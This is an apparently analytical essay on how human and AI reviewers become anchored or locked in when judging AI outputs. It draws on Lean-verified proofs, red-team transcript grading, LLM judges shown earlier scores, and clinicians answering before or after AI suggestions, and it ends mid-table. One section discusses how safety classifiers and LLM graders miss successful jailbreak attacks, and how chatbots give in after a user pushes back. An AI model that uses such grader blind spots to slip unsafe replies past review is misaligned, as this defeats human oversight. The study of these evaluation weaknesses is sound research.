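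*Turing Agent* (2026) explains that Lean's acceptance establishes only that the supplied statement is correct, so someone still has to compare that statement with the original claim, since a small difference can matter. Fukui describes how Thomas Hales spent years on a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports a later criticism that the proof's formal statement allowed an error term to depend on the particular packing, whereas the intended statement required a single constant for all packings.

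This comparison was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's community library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of the conjecture, written years before anyone had a proof to defend. OpenAI's ten August proofs also came with Lean versions, but Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 new definitions in the files that stated the theorems. A specialist has to check that each one matches the standard concept. The statements make up only about a quarter of one per cent of the Lean code, but few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to judge them. OpenAI's records listed the review status as "agent-reviewed".

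One of the ten proofs was still disputed after Lean had accepted it. It gave counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of a group's structure survives in a related algebra. Within a day, a critic objected that the groups it used lacked a property the conjecture requires. Others then found an apparent error in the critic's reasoning. Kallel and El Louadi say that some participants satisfied themselves by asking language models which side was right. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in September, report that the one assessment of this proof in their collection found no substantive error. They also cite separate AI-assisted work that found another counterexample, confirming that the conjecture is false.

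A Lean check should therefore narrow what a referee can reasonably dispute. If she rejected a proof because one inference looked wrong, and Lean then accepts it, she should drop that objection or show that the formal statement differs from the claim. A referee who does neither and keeps saying that the argument "can't be right" is locked in. A referee who treats the Lean certificate as final may close the question prematurely, without ever reading the definitions. A specialist could guard against this by writing down what the theorem must state before she opens the AI's formal version.

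Lean can also make a quick rejection easier to reverse. In 2026, Fukui submitted his own long proof about magic squares of square numbers to a journal. The reviewer declined to look for errors, because claimed proofs of that problem almost always contain a subtle mistake, and advised him to formalise the proof in Lean with the help of AI. When he did, he found that his argument depended on a claim he had never proved. The reviewer had reached a verdict early, without reading every step, but had also told Fukui what evidence would overturn it.

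## Judging a model from a series of outputs, including red-team transcripts

The reviewer who declined to look for errors in Fukui's proof relied on the poor record of earlier attempts at the same problem. People who review many outputs from one AI system build up their own record of that system, and they may give too much weight to the first outputs they see. They can then become locked in to a verdict on the system itself.

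Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, compared how first impressions affect experts and novices. They simulated an AI that named the insects and other arthropods in photographs. An entomologist on the team wrote the labels and highlighted the parts of each picture that supposedly justified them. All 111 participants judged the same 40 labels, 19 correct and 21 wrong. Some saw all the correct labels first, and the others all the wrong ones. Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five pictures and estimated its accuracy at the end.

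About half of the participants had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. The order in which they saw correct and incorrect labels strongly affected their trust, but it didn't have this effect on the novices, who were mostly computing students. Of the 28 trained participants who saw the correct labels first, 21 reported that their trust fell over time. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only 8 reported a rise. Eleven said they didn't trust the system at all, and five said their trust had fallen, although the labels were getting better. One wrote that the system "got much better towards the end, but by then I distrusted" it.

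### Trust and accuracy

Much of this difference would appear even if everyone had weighed the evidence perfectly. Participants based their trust ratings on what they had seen so far, and until the last picture the two groups had seen different evidence. The table shows the share of correct labels up to each point.

| Pictures seen | Correct labels first | Wrong labels first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
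| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

This share averages 80% in one order and 17% in the other across the eight times participants rated their trust. A gap in average trust is therefore not evidence of lock-in.

A system that is wrong more often than right is of little use to someone who can identify the insects herself. She can reasonably lose trust in it when the errors come late, and never gain any when they come first. This may explain why so few people gained trust as the labels improved, although that result looks more suspicious.

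The accuracy estimates are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels and the question had one right answer. Trained people who saw the correct labels first gave significantly higher estimates than those who saw the errors first. This primacy effect can't be explained by sensible guesses about whether the system was getting better or worse, because anyone who saw the errors first and thought it was improving should have given a higher estimate.

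The cause is less clear. People may have remembered the first pictures best, or their early opinion may have changed how they read the later labels. Participants also rated their confidence in every label, so researchers could check whether those who saw errors first doubted the correct labels more. The effect of order fell just short of statistical significance on a longer trust questionnaire at the end, though, and it didn't differ significantly between trained people and novices.

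The comparison with novices is limited evidence about the effect of expertise. Novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders, probably because they missed many of the errors. The two orders look much the same to someone who can't tell a right label from a wrong one. Nourani and colleagues accept that novices who could spot the errors might have reacted as the trained people did. A year of coursework is also a low bar for an expert. So people may need some knowledge before early errors can sway them, but the experiment doesn't show that more knowledge makes them more rigid.

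In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 non-specialist online workers checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The original table was on the same screen. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, and the other seven were the same for everyone. Whether the first three were right or wrong made no detectable difference to how many errors people caught among the other seven, or to how many correct figures they rejected. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

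The two results are compatible because three outputs make a weaker impression than twenty, and because Beck and colleagues measured how well people checked the next output, not what they thought of the system. A reviewer can distrust a system and still judge its next answer fairly if she can check it on the spot. Opinions formed before the task mattered more. Among participants surveyed about AI a week earlier, those with a favourable view of it let more errors through.

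### How a red-team transcript gets its verdict

Unlike Beck's workers, who could look up a figure, a reviewer usually can't look up whether a model's reply is harmful. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), testers tried to make a model behave badly, briefly described what they were attempting, and rated the success of their own attacks. Other people later rated 1,000 of these attacks, and agreement was low.

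Automated graders now do much of the judging in red teaming. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Researchers used a safety classifier in 51% of them, a language model as judge in 46%, and human annotators in 17%, often in combination. A human reviewer may therefore know what the tester wanted and what a grader decided before she reads the model's reply.

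Reviewers can legitimately consider the tester's aim when judging a reply. Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 replies by hand, using a rule that depended on the request. If the request concerned weapons or hacking, a reply counted as a successful attack when the model supplied steps, even if they wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm, so an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear might not count.

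But an alarming subject can also distort the verdict. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scored each reply without seeing the request, flagged 34 replies from one model that the human annotator had not counted as successful attacks. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A human is unlikely to mistake a refusal for compliance, but might find a vague reply more dangerous after reading a request about a bomb.

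A reviewer could guard against this by reading the reply and writing down what it would enable someone to do before reading the tester's description. This form of blinded sequencing would be imperfect, because the tester's own messages usually reveal the aim.

A grader's score is harder to set aside because it is usually right. The HarmBench classifier, a common choice, matched the human annotator's label on 97% of the 1,040 replies. When it labeled a reply harmless, the annotator agreed 98% of the time. A reviewer who noticed this could reasonably start to skim the replies it had labeled harmless. But the classifier missed 21 of the 48 attacks (44%) that the annotator considered successful, and a reviewer who always followed it would miss them too.

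In Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight graders, all eight gave the same verdict on 928 of the replies. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. Reviewers would therefore do better to focus on transcripts where graders disagree than to divide their time evenly. These figures depend on one annotator's labels and on old models, but the same problem arises whenever successful attacks are rare.

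A reader can also form a first verdict from the opening of a conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When a chatbot set a limit, such as refusing to diagnose a mental illness, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. When no prompt told the chatbot that the user was a teenager, pushing back raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points compared with accepting the limit. A reader who decides that a chatbot is safe when it first sets a limit may miss failures that occur after the teenager objects.

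### When reviewers disagree from the start

Showing that a reviewer is locked in to a wrong verdict requires knowing the right one, but specialists disagree on the right verdict for many transcripts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model replies to messages about mental health on eight qualities. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest on suicide and self-harm.

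The disagreement was systematic, with some psychiatrists scoring consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, while the others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to the person's culture. A psychiatrist who keeps her verdict after hearing a colleague's objection may therefore be applying a different standard rather than ignoring evidence.

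Jafari and colleagues also conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk instead of judging the eight qualities separately. If the psychiatrists formed that sense early, it could have determined all eight scores. But they may have formed it only after reading the whole reply, and the ratings can't show when it formed.

Reviewers' standards can differ simply because they use different cutoffs. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of automated red teaming in different languages and places, pairs of coders judged whether attacks had worked. Agreement was almost perfect for the United States pair (0.96) but only moderate for the India pair (0.65). One of the India coders was much more cautious than the other, and moving the cutoff for success from 4 to 3 raised their agreement to 0.985. The two coders saw nearly the same differences between outputs, but a researcher who looked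 only at their verdicts could mistake the one coder's caution for stubbornness.

Clinicians agree much better when they share a detailed set of questions and have practised using it. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, clinicians trained this way reached an agreement of 0.77 on simulated conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians who rated single exchanges reached only 0.31. The two groups rated different material, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training.

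Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had pairs of scientists judge whether 908 criticisms of research papers were correct. The pairs agreed on 86%, but kappa was only 0.28. Most of the criticisms were correct, so two scientists who answered at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. Successful attacks in Wan's data were even rarer than incorrect criticisms were in this study. Two reviewers who marked replies as successful at random, at the same rate as the annotator, would agree on 91% of them, and even 95% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.43. Kappa can understate agreement when one verdict is much more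 common than the other, and Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, which gives 0.82 for their data. A team that reports agreement should therefore also report how common each verdict was.

### Labels filled in beforehand

Agreement also rises when reviewers see the same suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label quotes from community discussions, mostly about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

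| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Majority votes exaggerate the effect on each person. By a rough calculation from the published figures, an individual chose a given GPT-4 label somewhere between 30% and 54% of the time unaided and about 70% of the time with suggestions, which is still a large change. The workers also felt more confident, though they did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task.

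Some of the change may have been an improvement, because the task had 20 labels and a suggestion can remind people of one they forgot. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggestions were more accurate and more consistent. They rejected some plainly wrong suggestions, such as those the model had based on a misleading keyword. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they can't say how many of the suggestions the workers should have accepted.

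The effect on measured performance is a problem either way. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the unaided workers' labels, it got 0.47 out of 1. The same model got 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. If a laboratory shows its reviewers an automated grader's verdicts and then tests that grader against their corrected labels, the result will partly measure how often the reviewers deferred to the grader.

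The effort required to disagree also affects judgments. Beck and colleagues had half of their workers type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and those workers rejected fewer figures than the others did. A review form that requires a written explanation for "unsafe" but not for "safe" could similarly lead reviewers to accept outputs early.

Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists might resist suggestions better and that researchers should test this. Professional developers kept most of an AI code reviewer's comments, so experience alone probably isn't enough. Specialists also have some reason to defer. In the study of 27 clinicians, an individual clinician's ratings matched an automated judge's slightly better than they matched another clinician's. But clinicians and judges can still disagree widely. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports 232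 disagreements between clinicians and a GPT-4o judge. In the most common kind, about a fifth of the total, the judge put a reply in the most dangerous category and a clinician considered it best practice. In those cases, a clinician who saw the judge's rating first would start from the opposite end of the scale from their own view.

### The transcript before this one

Reviewers usually read transcripts in batches, and one item can affect the verdict on the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found such effects in three sets of labels from online workers. After a poor item, people could score the next one higher or lower, depending on the task. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) said that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the following ones seemed more objective than they otherwise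 would have. Similarly, a reviewer could find a mildly harmful reply acceptable after reading five terrible ones.

An item's position in the sequence also affects its score. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored the same five items, using all 120 possible orders. Scores for good and bad items were closer together at the start of the sequence than at the end. Early caution is sensible, because someone who has seen one item doesn't know how good or bad the others will be. But it makes the first few scores less informative, and the distortion remains if reviewers never return to them. This is nearly the reverse of lock-in, since the workers began with weak opinions and became bolder.

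Even the order of questions about a single item can change the answers. In an experiment described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators decided whether tweets were hateful and whether they were offensive, and the share of tweets in each category depended on which question came first. A reviewer who has just called a reply harmful may likewise find it hard to say that the model followed its rules.

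Reviewers can also drift over days. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an irritating habit in academic prose, checked for this by secretly repeating 80 items for each of two annotators. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times, so they changed 24% and 16% of their labels without any new evidence. If specialists in a lock-in study change 20% of their verdicts after reading new evidence, the evidence may therefore have had no effect. Hidden repeats would show how much of the switching is noise.

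Many researchers randomise the order in which reviewers see items. In *GrandGuard* (2026), a study of chatbot safety for elderly users, 60 online workers each judged 33 or 34 prompts and the same number of replies in random order. This keeps order from favouring particular items on average, but it doesn't show how much order affected each person. Since every reply received 20 judgments in different positions, researchers could use the same data to measure that effect.

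No published experiment appears to have varied the order in which specialists read red-team transcripts. A suitable one would avoid the main weakness of the insect experiment by using only failures that both specialists and novices recognise. Both groups would read the same 40 transcripts, with the failures placed either early or late. They would then estimate how often the model had failed and judge a few borderline transcripts that were the same for everyone. If order changed the estimates but not the judgments of the borderline transcripts, reviewers would be locked in about the model while still judging its individual replies fairly.

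The copied conversations in SAFE-Teen suggest a second test, of lock-in within a single transcript, that doesn't require shuffling the turns. Two conversations could share the same safe opening, but then the chatbot would stay safe in one and give in to the user in the other. Half of the readers would record a verdict after the opening and again at the end, and the other half only at the end. It would be evidence of lock-in if recording an early verdict made readers more likely to pass the conversation in which the chatbot gives in.

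### Graders that see earlier scores

Replacing the human with a second AI grader doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation. The researchers had picked that score at random from values below the pass mark of 4.

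Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier one. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but almost zero for two of the Llama models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was weakest for code review. These models are now old.

The size of the earlier score sometimes made little difference. On one creative writing task, the average score GPT-4.1 gave fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, and its scores almost always began with a 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If GPT-4.1 had adjusted too little from the earlier score, it should have scored the text lower after the 1.0. It may instead have responded to being told that the text had already failed once, but the prompt also mentioned a revision and the number of attempts, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

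Such a shift isn't necessarily irrational, since the prompt presented the score as a real evaluation. But a second grader is supposed to add something new. Kapetanovic and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 222 messages that an earlier classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 22% of them when it didn't see the wrong label, and 11% when it did.

Suppose 5% of attacks succeed, and a grader is five times as likely to flag a successful attack as an unsuccessful one. If two graders independently flag a transcript, the chance that the attack succeeded rises to about 57%, but if the second grader copies the first, the chance is only about 21%. A human reviewer who sees two matching flags can't tell whether they are independent unless she knows what the second grader saw.

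Other irrelevant details can sway model graders. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in another paper called *Bias in the Loop*, had models choose the better of two pieces of code and added cues to the prompt, such as a claim that one was a refined version. The code was unchanged, but accuracy rose when the cue favoured the right answer and fell when it favoured the wrong one. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), reversing the order of the scoring criteria changed some of the ratings that GPT-5 and three other models gave to business plans.

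Telling a model to ignore the earlier verdict does not work reliably. In Kapetanovic's experiments, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy when GPT-4.1 classified messages, but not the drop in score when it graded a summary. Asking the model to reason step by step made that drop larger. The researchers' most direct remedy is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt. This is much easier with a model than with a colleague who has already seen the score.

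## Clinicians who record their own reading before they see the AI's

A hospital can ask a doctor to record her own reading before she sees the AI's. This adapts blinded sequencing, which forensic scientists developed for DNA and fingerprints. The AI's answer then can't anchor her initial reading, but she may cling to that reading when the AI disagrees, because she has an answer to defend.

*When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (2026) argues that, in medical training, students should list possible diagnoses before seeing the AI's. They can then compare the two lists, while students who start with the AI may only check its suggestions. The paper describes this argument as conceptual and not experimentally validated. The few trials that have compared the two orders don't clearly favour either.

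### Dog X-rays with the AI first or second

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI estimated the likelihood of each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's estimates alongside the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers before revealing the estimates, and could then revise their answers. Both groups had a median of nine years' experience. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists as the right answer.

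| | AI visible at once | AI visible after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The rows for right and wrong advice cover only findings on which radiologists should seldom disagree. Radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately followed it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The difference in overall agreement was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

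The red triangles provide better evidence of anchoring. A finding that the AI rated at 61% should look much like one it rated at 59%, but only the first got a triangle. At the threshold for a triangle, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start and by 11 points among those who answered first. Much of the smaller jump probably reflects the images themselves, because the radiologists who answered first had recorded nearly all their final answers before they saw any triangles.

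The clinicians revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. This looks like lock-in, because the AI was right on 94% of findings and the clinicians on 90%. Since they still disagreed with it on 11% of findings, the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements.

But the radiologists who saw the AI's reading from the start had no earlier answers to defend, and they still disagreed with it on 9% of findings. The AI was right in about two-thirds of those cases too. Having committed to an answer can therefore explain only a small part of the resistance. Most of it probably came from a general reluctance to trust the AI over their own judgment.

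Radiologists who recorded their own reading first also seemed less troubled by disagreement. When they reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. They often spent little time on the AI's estimates, which resembles premature closure. The differences in how often radiologists wanted a second opinion are uncertain too, because some never asked for one.

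### Physicians who consulted GPT-4 first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 could use the AI from the start. The other 43 wrote down their own answers first, pasted them into the system with the case, and then kept or revised them.

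Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterward. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores wasn't significant, and its 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of seeing the AI second to 7.6 points in favour of seeing it first. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten points.

The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and the next steps in the patient's care, where the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. That difference was significant but was one of several secondary comparisons. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the published version, says the trial's results should be treated as generating hypotheses rather than confirming them.

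Lock-in is one possible explanation for the gap, but the two groups also received different advice. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But in a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. Physicians who recorded their diagnoses first therefore often got their own ideas back instead of a second opinion.

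Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's mistaken reasoning can reduce an AI's accuracy. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight AI models in 21 configurations in total. When the prompt included the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the right diagnosis, the models listed the right diagnosis an average of 5.4 percentage points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. In three newer models, prompts such as a statement that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy.

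A simpler solution is to give the AI only the case and hide its answer until the doctor has recorded her own. Fogliato's trial worked this way, with AI estimates that came only from the images. The same design in a trial of doctors and language models could show whether committing first has a drawback of its own.

### How readily doctors give up a recorded answer

In several recent studies, every doctor with AI help answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. These studies can't compare answering first with seeing the suggestion first, but they show that a recorded answer isn't always hard to change.

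In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answers and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When the physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

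Committing first therefore didn't lock most of these physicians in, but it didn't reliably protect them from wrong AI answers either. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The researchers didn't randomly assign these views of the sources, so physicians already leaning towards the AI's answer may have been more inclined to find support for it.

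*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult kidney cases. Of these, 53 were randomly assigned to answer first, then see GPT-5's suggestion and revise if they wished. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, they corrected it 85 times out of 178 (48%).

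Clinicians who recorded their own reading first reportedly abandoned only 1 of 69 right answers after a wrong suggestion. This is probably weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because the 69 appear to be all their right first answers, including those GPT-5 agreed with. GPT-5 alone was right in 77% of cases, so it probably contradicted only a minority of the 69.

Another problem with committing first is that doctors who expect a suggestion may put less effort into the answer they record beforehand, so that answer may not reflect much independent thought. Among the doctors with AI help, 25% of first answers included the right diagnosis, compared with 37% of answers from doctors without it. This difference could also be due to chance or to the AI group's lower median experience (10 years, compared with 15).

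Other studies also found that clinicians moved partway towards the AI's answer. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, had five junior hormone specialists reconsider difficult cases after seeing an AI's diagnoses. Each specialist corrected between 35% and 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Their final estimates rose by about 0.55 points for each additional point in their own independent estimate and 0.44 for each additional point in the AI's.

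The paper treats this as anchoring, but nearly equal weights are sensible if the pathologist and the AI are about equally accurate and make independent errors. The weights would show lock-in only if the AI were clearly better.

These doctors changed their answers much more than the veterinary radiologists, who revised 5% of their conflicting answers. One possible reason is that the dermatology AI gave sources that a physician could check, while the X-ray AI gave a probability and a red triangle.

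### Radiographers who said they wouldn't change their minds

In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) asked 12 British radiographers to read 18 sets of bone X-rays each. After giving a diagnosis, the radiographers saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, then its classification of the X-rays as normal or abnormal. The researchers asked whether the AI would have changed the radiographers' minds. The radiographers said no at 179 of 216 decision points (83%), maybe at 35 and yes at 2.

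This is weak evidence of lock-in, mainly because the radiographers rarely had a reason to change. They completely disagreed with the AI's verdict at only 23 of the 216 decision points. Even if they had switched all 23 times, they would have kept their first decision 89% of the time.

The figure also describes what the radiographers thought they would do, not what they did. People can be wrong about this, as the chess players were about their own search. A radiographer may think of herself as independent but give in when a patient's treatment is at stake, or say "maybe" out of politeness and never change a decision. The researchers also used the radiographers' own majority view as the right answer, so they couldn't tell whether keeping a decision was a mistake.

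### Suggestions that arrive after the first diagnosis

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* measured how often doctors actually changed their diagnoses. In its first experiment, 194 family doctors in England read the opening of two cases, typed a diagnosis for each and rated their certainty. In one of the cases, they then saw a list of about 20 possible diagnoses, presented as coming from a computerised aid. After reading more about each patient, they changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 46.9% without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from the list lowering the odds of a change by a fifth to raising them by four-fifths.

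The suggestions came early in the case, but after the doctor's first diagnosis. In previous experiments, some of the same researchers had offered suggestions at the start of a consultation, without first asking for a diagnosis, and doctors became more accurate. The researchers suspect that having to state a diagnosis and a level of certainty made doctors in the new experiments less willing to change their minds. This would be the drawback that critics of committing first have in mind. But the previous experiments were also longer and more realistic and offered better rewards, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

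Two further experiments found that a list can reassure a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis. When a shorter list included the doctors' own diagnosis, 9% changed it. When the researchers removed each doctor's own diagnosis from the list for a new group, 19% changed it, about the same as with no list (18%). Doctors may have searched the list for their own answer and felt reassured when they found it.

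### When committing first pays

Whether committing first improves accuracy depends on how good the AI is and how the order changes the reader's response to it. In an invented example, a reader judges 100 yes-or-no cases and would get 70 right alone, with errors independent of the AI's. If she sees the AI's answer first, she ends up with it in 75% of the cases where only the AI is right and 50% of the cases where only she would have been right. If she commits first, she switches less, and these figures fall to 50% and 25%.

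| Cases out of 100 (invented) | AI that is right 80% of the time | AI that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 42 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 18 |
| Only the reader right | 14 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 12 |
| **Right in the end, AI first** | **81** | **69.5** |
| **Right in the end, reader commits first** | **78.5** | **72** |

With the better AI, a reader who commits to her own reading first gets 2.5 fewer answers right, because she avoids 3.5 of the AI's mistakes but also rejects 6 of its corrections. She would do slightly better by copying the AI every time, which would give her 80 right answers. With the worse AI, she gets 2.5 more right by committing first.

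In general, the change in right answers from committing first is:

(cases only the reader gets right × fall in following wrong advice) − (cases only the AI gets right × fall in following right advice)

In the example, committing to her own reading first makes the reader equally less likely to follow right and wrong advice, so it helps only if the AI is less accurate than she is. It could also help with a more accurate AI if forming her own view made her better at judging its answers. But with the 80%-accurate AI, she would have to follow wrong advice only 7% of the time, instead of 50%, to make up for the corrections she rejects.

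Among real readers in Fogliato's study, committing first was associated with accuracy two percentage points lower when the AI was right and four points higher when it was wrong. Roughly estimated, committing first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time, and it was right on 94% of all findings. In Bentegeac's kidney cases, GPT-5 alone scored 77% and unaided doctors 37%, so a doctor who became more reluctant to follow GPT-5 would probably lose more accuracy than she gained.

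### Whether experience changes the answer

These trials provide little evidence on whether committing first is worse for experts than for less experienced clinicians. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience didn't predict physicians' scores, but that result doesn't show whether the order affected senior and junior physicians differently. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference in the AI's benefit by experience, but warn that their trial was too small to rule one out.

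Experience may affect how much protection a reader needs. The 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* showed nine readers brain scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

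Each experience group apparently had only three readers, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds, recording their own reading first would mainly protect novices, because the AI's false marks didn't sway the very experienced readers. It could still make the experienced readers less accurate if they kept to their own mistakes when the AI was right.

### When the AI's output is the thing under review

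In most of these trials, the AI gave advice about a patient the doctor could assess without it. The programmer reviewing the refund patch can't judge the patch before she sees it, so she can only decide beforehand what it should do. That takes a few minutes for a small patch, but working out a research proof independently could take more time than the AI saved.

The goal is also different, because a doctor with an AI adviser wants the right diagnosis, while a reviewer is there to catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI is usually better than the doctor, following it will raise her average accuracy, but a reviewer who always follows the AI will catch no mistakes. A reviewer's accuracy when the AI is wrong therefore deserves more weight than it gets in an overall average, although rejecting sound work also does harm. An independent first judgment is thus more valuable in review than it was for the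 veterinary radiologists.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked a first reading of each woman's mammograms, made by either an AI or another radiologist. They could confirm, dismiss or add marks. Their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from another radiologist.

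These second readers evidently didn't just accept the AI's opinion, but its mistakes may also have been easier to correct. The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm by looking at one spot but may have to search the whole image to find a missed cancer. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first. Unlike the programmer, these radiologists could have examined the original images before seeing the first reading.

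## Reflection, checklists and hypothesis tables as structured review

A reviewer who can't form an opinion before seeing an AI's work can still follow a structured review after her first verdict. She might have to reread the patch, list other explanations for a failing test, or work through a checklist. These steps change what she examines, whereas telling her to take her time or warning her about confirmation bias only urges her to be careful.

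Telling people to be careful seems to do little by itself. *Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which researchers told doctors either to diagnose cases as quickly as possible or to be careful and reflective. Diagnoses were equally accurate under both instructions. In another experiment it cites, doctors who summarised each case and listed alternatives before making any diagnosis did no better than doctors who gave the first plausible answer.

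Mamede and colleagues think reflection helps when doctors go back to a case to check a diagnosis they have already made, because they may notice findings they overlooked or misread. A doctor who is merely trying to be careful from the start does not yet have a diagnosis to check.

### Returning to the case

Their own trial involved 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss board examination in internal medicine and averaged about five years' experience. The physicians read eight difficult cases and gave a quick diagnosis for each. They then saw each case again, with no new information, and gave a final diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups with different instructions for the second look. A correct answer scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

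| Instruction for the second look | First score | Final score | Time on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
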